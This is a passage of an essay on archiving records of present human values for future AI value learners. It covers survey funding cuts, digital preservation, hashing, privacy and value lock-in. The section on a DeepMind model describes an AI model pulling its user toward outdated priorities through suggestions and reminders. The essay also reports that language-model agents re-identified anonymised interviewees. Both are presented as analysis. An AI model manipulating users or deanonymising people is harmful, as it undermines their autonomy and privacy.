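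Those contributions have been hard to access. A member of the Assemblée nationale complained that the government had promised transparency but put only a 185-page summary online in June 2019. The originals went to local archives, where readers needed special permission. The government told the Assemblée that there had been only about ten requests in the whole country, all for journalism. Still, *Déchiffrer les cahiers de doléances*, by Baciocchi, Benoit-Lévy and colleagues, presents a detailed study by historians of one department, the Somme.

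In March 2025 the deputies voted unanimously to publish the notebooks, and in April ministers opened the archives. Anyone can now consult the notebooks and order copies. Putting them online has taken longer. A working group had to cancel a meeting in September 2025 because the government had fallen, according to a ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Annulation de la publication des cahiers d'expression libre*. The group met again in October.

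DITP's *Mise en ligne des cahiers de doléances du Grand Débat national* (2026), a statement from the French government's public reform office, describes the current plan to publish 20,000 notebooks written by more than 200,000 people. An AI will transcribe the scans, software will remove personal details, and a research campus near Paris will put everything online by 2027. Jacquot's *Grand débat, conventions, enquêtes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 France's audit court was still urging the state to use the Grand débat material.

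The 1.9 million contributions to the online part of the consultation were easy to publish, but according to the Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2025), the organisers had not foreseen that they would lack tools powerful enough to handle so many. Because the text survives, others can still analyse it, which they could not do for a meeting that left only a summary. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), for example, is an annotated collection of citizens' contributions, which its creators believe to be the largest that anyone has shared.

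### Would a different room have reached a different view?

The conclusions in these records may depend on the setting, and the same people might have reached different ones with another chairperson or other neighbours at the table. There is good evidence for this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push like-minded groups towards extremes, because people hear mostly arguments for one side and want to fit in. The Habermas Machine brought people closer together, while exchanging opinions alone did not. America in One Room used balanced briefings, mixed groups and private ratings to avoid Sunstein's two causes, and it usually brought the parties closer.

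The influence of moderators is harder to judge. More than 90% of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests there was little open pressure, but people may not notice when a moderator lets one argument run on and cuts another short. The evidence also comes from the people who developed Deliberative Polling. A stronger test would randomly assign moderators with different styles to similar groups and compare the results.

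Who attends a deliberation also matters. Only registered voters could take part in Dallas, so the sample included no undocumented immigrants, although many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences came up. Opinions still moved in immigrants' favour. They might have moved further if undocumented immigrants had been present, or less if participants had then felt unable to speak frankly. AI mediation could also keep people away, because some groups are much less willing to accept it, according to evidence cited in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*.

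The sceptic is therefore right that no single discussion reveals what people would think after reflection. But every theory of reflection raises the same problem, because the learner must choose the conditions under which to imagine people reflecting. Real discussions are at least evidence of how much those conditions matter. If fifty groups with different moderators, briefings and members all turn against a proposal, that is much better evidence of people's considered view than one group's unanimous vote. If the groups' conclusions vary with the moderator, the learner should be very unsure what the considered view is, or whether there is one.

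### What to write down

A usable record of a disagreement would let someone who wasn't there work out who thought what, why, and under what conditions. The last column shows what this could mean for a meeting about the hospital's proposal.

| Part of the record | What to keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Each person's view before and after, in their own words as well as on a scale | Helen and Marcus both start at 2 out of 10 |
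| Reasons | The argument each person gives, and what would change their mind | Helen would accept the AI if the family had to approve |
| Concessions | Points that someone grants without changing sides | Marcus admits that some families know exactly what the patient wanted |
| Changes of mind | When they happened, what came just before, and whether they lasted | Priya turns against the proposal after a nurse describes a family quarrel, and still opposes it a year later |
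| Minority reports | A statement by those who reject the result, which they write themselves | Marcus explains why he won't sign the group's recommendation |
| Who was absent | Whom the organisers invited, who refused or left early, and whom the rules excluded | Nobody at the meeting has ever been unconscious in hospital |
| Rules of discussion | The question, briefing materials, moderator's instructions, time limits, voting method and any use of AI | The moderator asks for objections before support |

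The organisers should keep the original recording or transcript where participants consent, because anyone who fills in this table has to interpret what people meant. Marcus may think he described an exception but conceded nothing. If he can read the entry and add a correction, the archive should keep both versions.

Recruiting people, moderating the meetings and checking the transcripts cost far more than storing the text. The Durham discussions in *CIG* average about 210 turns of 39 words each, or roughly 8,000 words, so the plain text of a thousand such meetings would fit easily on a phone. An organiser who has already paid for a meeting could add much of the rest of the record cheaply by asking everyone for their view and main reason before it starts and again as they leave.

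## How are such records lost, and what does it take to keep them?

The text of a thousand meetings may fit on a phone, but a phone from 2026 probably won't switch on in 2076. To keep the text readable until then, people will have to copy it to new equipment several times, and someone will have to pay them. Many records are lost long before storage becomes the problem, and some are never made because a funder cancels the survey that would have produced them.

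### When a survey stops

The General Social Survey depends on the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The directorate also supports the country's main academic election survey. On 3 April 2026 the Trump administration proposed dissolving it, in a budget request that would cut NSF's funding by 54%. According to the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026), NSF's leaders reportedly told staff the same day that they would start dissolving it before Congress had decided.

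On 17 August NSF announced 12 calls for research proposals, worth over $1.5 billion. None came from the social science directorate, according to COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026). An NSF spokesperson said the directorate "has not been shut down" and described the changes as planning for the next fiscal year. But McMurray (2026), in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*, also reports a hiring freeze. A former program director told her that nobody was replacing staff whose terms ended, so the directorate would struggle to award grants quickly even if money came back.

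Scientific societies and two researchers sued on 9 November to stop the closure. Their complaint, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026), alleges that NSF has already reassigned nearly all the directorate's permanent staff. It also cites a congressional report directing NSF to cut the directorate's budget by no more than 5%. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's social science funding fell by 40% between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years. As of early December 2026, the directorate still exists, but NSF plans to close it during the fiscal year that began in October.

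The 2026 round of the General Social Survey looks safe. People can log in to answer it through NORC's *Welcome to the 2026 General Social Survey!* (2026), and the data are expected next year, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology Professor to Add Questions to 2026 General Social Survey*. The 2028 round is much less certain. NSF planned to pay for both rounds with a single award of $14–16 million over four years, according to its *General Social Survey Competition*. The award it made is for just under $8 million and ends in August 2027, according to NSF's *GSS*. That is about half the planned money for half the planned time, so it may cover only one round.

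Missing only the 2028 round would do limited damage if the survey returned in 2030, because most opinions change slowly. But Kim and Lee's method of filling gaps relies on answers to other questions from the same year, and there might be none from 2028. If the survey stopped for good, the damage would grow every year.

The Demographic and Health Surveys cover births, deaths and health in low- and middle-income countries. They also record how many children people would ideally have and whether they think a husband is ever justified in beating his wife. The United States funded the programme for 40 years and stopped in February 2025. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, reports that the United States ended a $236.8 million contract that was supposed to run until 2029 and halted more than two dozen surveys in progress.

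The cut also affected completed surveys. King explains in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* that for a while new researchers could not register to download the old data. Nobody had deleted the data, but ICF ran both the surveys and the archive, and the same funder had paid for both.

The Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies then gave $43 million between them. By May 2026 the programme had 15 surveys under way, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The programme is narrower than it was, some countries are still looking for money, and the Gates grant ends in 2028. ICF has also asked other organisations to host copies of the archive, which holds more than 470 surveys according to The DHS Program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

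Losing these surveys would matter most in countries with little other data. PRB reports that they supply 57% of the UN's data on child deaths in the least developed countries, compared with 16% worldwide, and that a few countries depend on them for 80–90% of all their population data. A country that can hardly count deaths without these surveys probably has few other records from which a learner could reconstruct its people's attitudes.

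### Data that stay with the researcher

Much of the best evidence about people's reasons comes from small studies, and the data often stay with whoever collected them. In *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age* (2014), Vines, Albert and colleagues asked for the data behind 516 biology papers aged 2 to 22 years. Among the papers whose authors said what had happened to the data, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% with each year of age. The odds of finding a working email address for an author fell by 7% a year.

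Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 90% of datasets exist at the start, the odds that a dataset exists are 9 to 1. If those odds fall 17% a year, about 58% of the datasets would remain after ten years and 18% after twenty. These papers reported measurements of plants and animals, so the rate may be different for interviews. The causes would be much the same, though, because old hard drives fail whatever data they hold.

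Even recent data can be unavailable. For *Many Researchers Were Not Compliant with Their Published Data Sharing Statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 medical and biological papers whose authors had said in print that they would share it. Only 6.8% sent the data. Some of the others may have had good reasons not to, such as a promise to patients.

Researchers can keep their data understandable and shareable by depositing it in a public archive when the study ends. At that point, they still remember what the columns mean and can still ask participants for permission to share the data. Ten years later, they may have only poorly labelled files to work from.

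### Web pages and private logs

Ordinary people now argue with each other largely on websites, which disappear quickly. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled nearly a million web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 were no longer available. Twitter posts disappeared faster, and nearly one in five were no longer publicly visible within a few months.

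These figures overstate how much a future learner would have lost. Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, an organisation that saves copies of web pages, so every page in the study that vanished had already been saved. The figures instead show how many pages a learner could read only from such copies.

AI has made some websites less willing to let archives copy them. In August 2025 the discussion site Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving anything but its home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Archive's copies. *News publishers limit Internet Archive access due to AI scraping concerns*, a January 2026 article by Nieman Lab, reports similar restrictions at the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. The publishers have a legitimate complaint, since AI companies can use an open archive to get around their terms. But the restrictions mean that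 if Reddit shuts down, a 2026 argument there about whether to put a parent in a nursing home may be lost.

National libraries offer a way around this problem. British law has let a few libraries copy UK websites since 2013, but people generally have to read the copies on the libraries' premises. An archive that saved pages now but kept them closed for decades would be little use to a company looking for training data, and it would still have the pages in 2076.

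People ask chatbots whether to leave a marriage or report a colleague, and often explain their reasons at length, so the logs may be the most detailed record of moral uncertainty ever made. Outsiders can't copy these logs, and the companies that hold them decide how long to keep them. In 2025 Anthropic set the period at up to five years for users who let it train on their chats, and generally 30 days for those who don't. The WildChat dataset exists only because its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to the models.

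Researchers may be unable to use data even after a library has them. Twitter agreed in 2010 to give the Library of Congress every public tweet since 2006. The library collected all public tweets until the end of 2017 and only a selection after that, and years later it had still not opened the collection to researchers. European law now lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks to society, but it doesn't provide for a permanent copy.

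### Files that survive without their meaning

In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by making a new one. About a million people took part, many of them schoolchildren who described daily life where they lived. The BBC put the results on laser discs that needed a particular player and computer. In 2002 anyone who read medieval Latin could still read the original from 1086, but hardly any working machines remained for the discs, and researchers had to build software that imitated one.

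A powerful AI could probably have decoded the disc format easily, so there is less reason to worry about unusual file types than archivists used to think. But if a column headed "v47" contains only the numbers 1 to 5 and the codebook is lost, no amount of intelligence can establish whether 5 means "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". A learner might guess from how v47 relates to other answers, but it would then be using its own theory of what people value to decide what they said.

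The wording of a question can matter as much as the coding. In 1992 the Roper company asked Americans whether it seemed possible or impossible to them that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened, and 22% answered "possible". The double negative had confused people. When Roper asked again in 1994 with a clearer question, the share was about 1%. A file with only the label "Holocaust denial, 22%" would badly mislead a learner about Americans in 1992.

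A survey's question wording, sampling method and coding scheme are *metadata*, the description that makes the record usable later. Metadata takes up little space compared with the answers and is easily separated from them. For example, exporting a survey from statistical software to a simple spreadsheet usually keeps the numbers but drops the labels that explain them.

### What an archive has to do

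The most widely used preservation standard is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which space agencies developed because they had the same trouble with old satellite data. It sets out an archive's responsibilities but does not prescribe software or storage. The archive must obtain enough legal and technical control over the material to preserve it, decide which readers the material is being preserved for, and make sure they can understand it without asking its creators. It must also follow documented procedures for protecting the material and give readers evidence that what they receive is authentic.

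An archive that follows the Open Archival Information System (OAIS) model stores each file with the information needed to understand and preserve it. If the archive received a transcript and ratings from the meeting where Helen, Marcus and Priya discussed AI-signed consent forms, it would store such information with both.

| What OAIS keeps with the file | For the hospital meeting |
|---|---|
| Representation information | The file format, and that 0 meant "strongly oppose" and 10 "strongly support" |
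| Reference | A permanent identifier that other works can cite |
| Context | Why the hospital called the meeting, and the text of its proposal |
| Provenance | Who recorded and transcribed it, and every change since |
| Fixity | A way of checking that the file is unaltered |
| Access rights | Who may read it, when, and what the participants agreed to |

The hardest OAIS requirement to meet here is defining the archive's *designated community*, the readers it serves. An archive for sociologists can assume that its readers know what a random sample is. Nobody knows what a value learner in 2076 will already understand. It may know far more statistics than any sociologist but not know why someone in a recorded discussion laughed when the moderator mentioned parking. The safest course is to explain more about local circumstances than any present reader would need, especially jokes, slang and that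 week's news.

Archives also need copies in different places. A fire in 1921 damaged most of the population schedules from the 1890 US census, and counties generally held no duplicates. The government later destroyed almost all of what was left, and about 6,000 names survive from a count of nearly 63 million people.

Suppose each copy of an archive has a 10% chance of being lost in any decade, and copies fail independently. The chance of losing all three of three copies in one decade is then 0.1%. If nobody checks the copies for fifty years, each has about a 41% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing all three is nearly 7%. If someone checks them at the end of every decade and replaces any that are lost, the chance of losing all three over fifty years drops to about 0.5%.

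The calculation doesn't hold if one event can destroy every copy. If one funder pays for every copy and has a 5% chance per decade of ending that funding, the archive has at least a 5% chance per decade of vanishing, however many copies it has. Copies of the Demographic and Health Surveys in three data centres would have been safe from a fire, but not necessarily from the US funding cut of February 2025. Independent copies need different funders, software and legal systems. A ransomware attack on the British Library in October 2023 took its web archive offline for months, and a copy on the same network would have gone offline too.

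Archivists also need to convert files regularly to newer formats, a process they call *migration*. Each conversion can introduce errors. For instance, a program might turn every "don't know" into a zero, making thousands of undecided people look like opponents. An archive should keep the original file with every converted one so that a later reader can find the mistake.

Records stored on more durable materials could be copied less often. In 2026 Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that they had used lasers to write 4.8 terabytes into glass 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. That is enough for 48 million interview transcripts of 100 kilobytes each. Extrapolation from much shorter ageing tests at high temperatures suggests that the data would last for more than 10,000 years. Anyone who found the glass would still need a suitable microscope and an explanation of how the data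 is encoded.

### Proving when a record was made

A learner that finds a diary dated 2026 will need to check whether someone forged it in 2045. Archivists can make this much easier to check with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the diary produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the archive publishes the hash in 2026, anyone in 2076 can recompute it from the diary and compare it with the published one.

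The date is only as reliable as the place where it is published. Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) describes how to link hashes in a chain so that even the company running the service cannot backdate one. From 1995, a company using this method printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*, so a forger would have to alter every library's copy of the newspaper to falsify a date. Some newer services publish their hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain for the same purpose.

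One published hash can cover a whole archive. The archive computes a hash for each interview, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats until only one is left. For a million interviews, it can later prove that any one of them was included by supplying about 20 other hashes, without revealing any of the other interviews.

Short answers need an extra precaution. If a file contains only "Nadia: yes", anyone can hash "Nadia: yes" and "Nadia: no" and see which one matches. The archive has to add a long random number to each answer before hashing it, and keep the number secret for as long as the answer must stay secret.

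A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. If a diary dated 2015 is stamped in 2026, the stamp shows that nobody forged it with the AI of 2045, but someone could still have forged it in 2026. An archive therefore also needs ordinary evidence of origin, such as the interviewer's name, the original recording and the invitation letter. Hash functions also become insecure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a function that much of the internet had relied on. Archives have to stamp their holdings again with a stronger function before the old one fails.

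### The most useful interviews are the easiest to recognise

Removing names does little to disguise people in a detailed record. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated in *Estimating the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models* that 15 demographic facts, such as date of birth, postcode and number of children, would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans.

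AI has made it easier to identify people from what they say. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to try to identify 24 of the scientists interviewed. The models connected six of the interviews to particular publications, and in some cases to one person. People who explain why they left a church or ended a pregnancy have more to lose from being identified than scientists talking about their work.

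An archivist can't always remove identifying details without also removing the reason for a person's choice. Relatives, ward staff and perhaps readers of the local paper would recognise the woman who would refuse an AI's signature because of what happened to her father in hospital, but a learner can't explain her refusal without that story. Changing the town or giving an age as "forties" often helps, but sometimes the identifying detail is itself the reason for the person's choice.

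### Opening the records later

Archives have long protected people's privacy by keeping records closed for a set period. The US government keeps personal census records closed for 72 years, so the 1950 records opened in April 2022. If the same rule applied to an interview from 2026, it would open in 2098, when a woman interviewed at twenty would be ninety-two.

People do accept such terms when asked. In 2001 Australia's census let people choose whether to have their named answers kept and opened after 99 years, and just over half said yes. Ireland's 2022 census form had a space for a voluntary message that will stay sealed for a century. But because Australia asked, nearly half its population will be missing from the named records, and those people are unlikely to be a random sample.

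Sealed records would be useless to a value learner that starts work in 2035 unless it could use them under supervision. Many archives already let approved researchers analyse sensitive files on a secure computer, and staff check the results before they leave the building. A learner could work the same way, taking away an estimate of how many people would refuse an AI's signature but not their stories. The checks would have to be stricter than today's, because a model trained on interviews can memorise passages and later repeat them to anyone.

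Whether records stay sealed also depends on whoever has the power to open them. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census, and the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service information about individual Japanese Americans. Researchers for Boston College recorded former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland and led them to expect that the tapes would stay secret during their lifetimes. In 2011 the British authorities asked for some of the tapes for a murder investigation, and American courts ordered the college to hand over parts of them. The most an archivist can honestly promise is to resist such demands.

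### Agreeing to uses that nobody can describe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need and to ask people's permission for many new uses. It relaxes these rules for archiving in the public interest and for research, as long as there are safeguards. A person's right to have data erased doesn't apply if erasure would seriously damage the archive's purpose. The regulation doesn't cover dead people's data, although individual countries may protect them.

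These exceptions are meant for bodies with a legal duty to preserve records, such as national archives, so an AI company could not keep its chat logs forever just by calling them an archive. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about religious beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation, which is some of the information a value learner would most need.

People may also give legal permission for uses they did not know they were agreeing to. From 1990 researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people with high rates of diabetes. The consent form covered behavioural and medical disorders in general. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled in 2010, paid $700,000 and returned the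 blood.

Nobody in 2026 can describe what a value learner will do with an interview in 2076, so nobody can give fully informed consent to it. Nadia can still decide whether AI systems may learn from her interview, whether they may use it only to study people of her time or also to make decisions affecting others, and whether any of this should change when she dies. She can also name a body to make decisions she can't foresee, and the archive can contact her again while she is alive. Her answers would belong in the archive too, since they are evidence of what she values.

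Groups raise a further problem, because ten members of a small community who describe its customs also reveal a lot about the hundreds who said nothing. The Havasupai objected partly as a people, and individual consent forms gave them no way to do that. An archive could also ask a community's institutions for consent, though a leader who refuses on everyone's behalf may be silencing members who disagree.

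### When it is better to delete

In 1940 the Netherlands had excellent population records that included people's religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews were murdered, a much higher share than in France or Belgium, and historians consider the quality of the records one reason. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry. The officials who built the registry had meant no harm, but no privacy policy they wrote could have bound the occupiers.

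An archive of present values would contain more dangerous information than that registry did, because it would identify people's beliefs and also show how to change them. The entry recording that Priya turned against the hospital's proposal after a nurse described a family quarrel would help a learner understand her, but it would be just as useful to someone trying to manipulate her or thousands of people like her. Deleting the archive would remove this danger, while sealing it would only reduce the danger for as long as the seal held.

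People may also speak frankly only because they expect the record to disappear. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case brought by newspapers against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that its users had deleted. The order lapsed after some months, but users now know that deleted chats may be kept. Someone who expects a historian to read her messages might not ask about an abortion, so keeping everything could leave the archive with fewer frank records.

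These arguments are strongest for chat logs and other data that people produced without thinking of posterity, and weaker for an interview that someone gave in order to be remembered. Deletion should probably remain the default for the logs. A company could invite its users to donate particular conversations, as WildChat did, and let them reread each one before it enters the archive. For interviews, it may be enough to destroy the list that connects names to transcripts once nobody needs to contact the participants again. Readers could still identify some speakers from their transcripts, and the archive should let those people withdraw them while they are alive. The archive can leave the published hash in place, because nobody can recover a long interview from it.

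## Would keeping a record of present values bind the future to them?

Some people would want to delete an archive of present values even if it posed no risk to privacy. Those values almost certainly contain serious mistakes, and a powerful AI that learned from the archive might enforce them for a very long time.

A value learner built in 1700 with excellent records would have found wide acceptance of slavery and of husbands' authority over their wives. Its builders could have led it to respect both without any malice, just by asking it to respect what people valued. It would be surprising if people in 2026 were the first generation to get everything important right, and they can't leave their errors out of the archive because they don't know which of their beliefs are errors.

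The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AI could make such errors permanent. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes his comparison of the present with China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when philosophies competed more than two thousand years ago. He likens Chinese culture at that time to molten glass, which could have taken many shapes but had set by the Song dynasty. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar period and that new technology could end it. Software can be copied exactly and doesn't age, so a group that came to power with the help of AI might keep its values in force indefinitely.

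In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. Companies, cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values often change, and so does software. This is a good reason to doubt that lock-in is likely, but it is less reassuring about the archive, because a serious mistake entrenched for even a century would do great harm.

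A carefully checked archive could bind the future more tightly to present values. By 2076, a value learner might have such an archive from 2026 and a much larger body of recent text, much of it written by AI. If the learner gives more weight to evidence whose author is certainly human, it will favour the values of 2026, and a better archive will strengthen this effect. Politicians could also present the archive as the authentic views of the last people whose opinions AI had not yet shaped.

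### Keeping a record and obeying it

A record of present values would give the people of 2026 power over the future only if the learner counted their opinions as votes or followed them as instructions. The learner could instead treat an opinion from 2026 as evidence of what people thought, or as an argument to consider on its merits. Historians similarly read defences of the slave trade without doing what the writers wanted.

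The Chinese state has tried to fix people's values both by destroying old books and by making careers depend on a particular reading of them. According to the historian Sima Qian, the First Emperor ordered the burning of most philosophical books in private hands in 213 BC, partly to stop scholars from using the past to criticise the present. Many of the texts survived. For most of the period from 1313 to 1905, candidates for government posts had to study the Confucian classics as the twelfth-century scholar Zhu Xi had interpreted them.

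Deleting the archive would therefore be poor protection against lock-in. A government that wanted to entrench its own values would benefit if nobody could find out what the alternatives had been. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill points out that cultures can spread through conquest, immigration or population growth, none of which shows that their values are better. He also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the best moral arguments affect what people believe, but only weakly. If he is right, people in 2076 will need the losing side's arguments to judge whether a view lost the debate or declined because its supporters had fewer children.

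MacAskill hopes that humanity will have a "long reflection", a safe and stable period for working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to arrange this, and to restrain competition meanwhile, might lock in values itself. An official archive that held the only records of the past would carry a similar risk, which is another reason to have several archives under independent control.

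Keeping a record of present values is hard to separate from obeying them if developers train a model directly on the archive. A chatbot trained to give the answers that people preferred in 2026 will keep giving them, whatever its developers intended the data for. It would be safer for a learner to consult the archive as a record of what people valued at a particular date than to use it as the standard for good behaviour, though later developers could still ignore that advice.

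### An assistant with an old picture of its user

An AI can hold people back even if it keeps learning about them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all at Google DeepMind, study this with a simple mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*.

Suppose Priya's priorities lie on a scale from 0 (work first) to 1 (family first). She has always been at 0, and her AI assistant knows it. Then she has a child, and the priorities that would suit her new life are at 1. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the model is

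$$M'=(1-\lambda)M+\lambda V,\qquad V'=V+\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V)$$

where *V* is Priya's current position, *M* is the assistant's estimate of it, and *E* is the position that suits her circumstances. A prime marks the value at the next step. The assistant updates its estimate at rate *λ*, and Priya learns from experience at rate *w*. The assistant also pulls her towards its estimate with strength *α*, perhaps by suggesting evening meetings and reminding her how much she wanted a promotion. (This *α* has nothing to do with the one that weighted past wishes in Konya and colleagues' formula.)

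Suppose *V* and *M* start at 0, *E* is 1, and *λ* and *w* are both 0.1. In the first step, experience moves Priya to 0.1. In the second, it moves her another 0.1 × 0.9, to 0.19. But if *α* is 0.5, the assistant, which still estimates her at 0, pulls her back by 0.5 × 0.1, so she reaches only 0.14. After ten steps she is at 0.65 without the pull and 0.25 with it. Reaching 0.9 takes her 22 steps without the pull and nearly 150 with it.

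She does get there eventually, because the assistant's estimate catches up with her and the pull disappears. If her circumstances keep changing at a steady speed, though, she never catches up. Tomašev and colleagues derive how far behind she stays, which in steps comes to

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

That is 10 steps without the pull and 60 with it. If the assistant updated five times as fast, at *λ* = 0.5, she would be only 20 steps behind.

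The researchers also simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant and with values on 60 scales instead of one. A stronger pull left people less suited to their circumstances and slower to recover from sudden changes. After an extreme change, strongly influenced people stayed badly adapted but kept using their assistants heavily. They had no reason to complain, since each assistant still agreed with its user.

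The effect can spread to institutions that follow public opinion. Suppose these institutions respond to public opinion as fast as Priya responds to experience, with everything else unchanged. Society's norms would then move half as fast as they would under outside pressures alone, or one-seventh as fast if everyone's assistant pulled as hard as hers.

An archive is like an estimate that never updates, so *λ* is 0. With *α* at 0.5, Priya would settle for good at

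$$V=\frac{\alpha M+wE}{\alpha+w}=\frac{0+0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.17$$

and no amount of further experience would move her. With *α* at zero, she would reach 1 whatever the archive contained. In this model, then, the old record does no harm unless something pulls people towards it.

The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past selves, so these calculations are not evidence that real assistants do. It also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that young people never replace old ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could reduce its pull when its user is out of step with the times, but a real assistant has no direct way to measure *E*.

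The lock-in objection makes one assumption of the model especially important, that *E* is the right place to be. If a dictatorship rewarded people for informing on their neighbours, the model would count reluctance to inform as poor adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that attachment to older values might protect people from some harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights. Under the dictatorship, the pull that keeps Priya from adjusting to motherhood might also keep her from informing on her neighbours.

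### Nine centuries instead of one snapshot

A learner with records only from 2026 might assume present values are permanent, since it would have no evidence of how they had changed. With a dated series of records, it could see that majorities have often abandoned their views and may do so again. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a series in *ProgressGym* to test whether AI could learn from the history of moral change.

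"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" uses 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of the nine centuries, it further trains two versions of Meta's Llama 3 language model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text to represent the people of the time. It uses 5,104 questions to score each model on 19 aspects of its values, then uses the scores to measure how similar any two models are.

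An AI then had to work through the centuries in order, learning from the preferences of each simulated population. The researchers set it three tasks.

- **Follow:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** get close to the values of later centuries as well.
- **Coevolve:** do this while the AI's answers also retrain the simulated people, so that its mistakes can hold them back.

The simplest method was to realign the AI with each century's preferences as they arrived. Two other methods extended the trend in preferences and aligned the AI with the forecast. The table gives each method's best score when the researchers trained with direct preference optimization. Higher scores are better, but they are on different scales for different tasks.

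| Task | Realign each century | Forecast one century ahead | Forecast two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Forecasting didn't help with prediction here, although the two-century forecast did best when the AI could influence people. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same forecast did best at both following and predicting. But on the task where the AI could influence people, forecasting with that training method damaged the AI's ability to follow instructions so badly that it got no score. The results, which Qiu and colleagues call exploratory, are too mixed to show that an AI can anticipate moral change.

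The historical record behind the models is also narrow. English accounts for 99.94% of the documents, and one collection of legal texts makes up more than two-thirds of the material by length. The researchers acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3, unlike Talkie, had already been trained on a great deal of modern text. Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, later studied the feedback loop between people and AI in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

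A more serious problem with the scoring is that the second and third tasks count movement towards later centuries as progress, so an AI would gain points for predicting a change for the worse. A series of records can show a learner which way opinion moved, but the learner would need some other standard to judge whether the change was good. The reasons people gave at the time would be more useful for this than the trend.

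### The nobleman's promise

Philosophers have also asked which version of a person others should listen to when that person's values change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes his request that she regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self".

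Years later he inherits the land and asks her to revoke the document. She believes that the man she made the promise to no longer exists, and that nobody else can release her from it.

Her view fits an earlier account of personal identity. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that a person's survival over time consists of physical and psychological continuity, and that the links can be strong or weak. Direct links include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a character trait. If few of them remain between a man at 25 and the same man at 50, it may make sense to treat the two as different selves, and the older man is less bound by the younger one's commitments.

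The document gives the wife proof, which memory might not, of what her husband wanted and that he foresaw his change of mind and rejected it. But it has moral force because he asked her to hold to it and she agreed. Someone who told the World Values Survey in 2024 that AI is bad for humanity did not ask anyone to enforce that opinion in 2076. An archive of ordinary survey answers contains no promises to keep, even on a view that takes past selves very seriously.

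*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit allows. The wife, for example, may have changed as much as her husband. The reasoning that stops him from releasing her could then also free her from a promise her younger self made. The peasants need the land whether the younger or the older husband is asking. If the young man had written down his reasons for giving it away, the couple could judge those reasons without first settling whether he was still the same person.

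### Giving past selves some weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person decide on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future, using a weighted average of those selves' values. One of his examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place.

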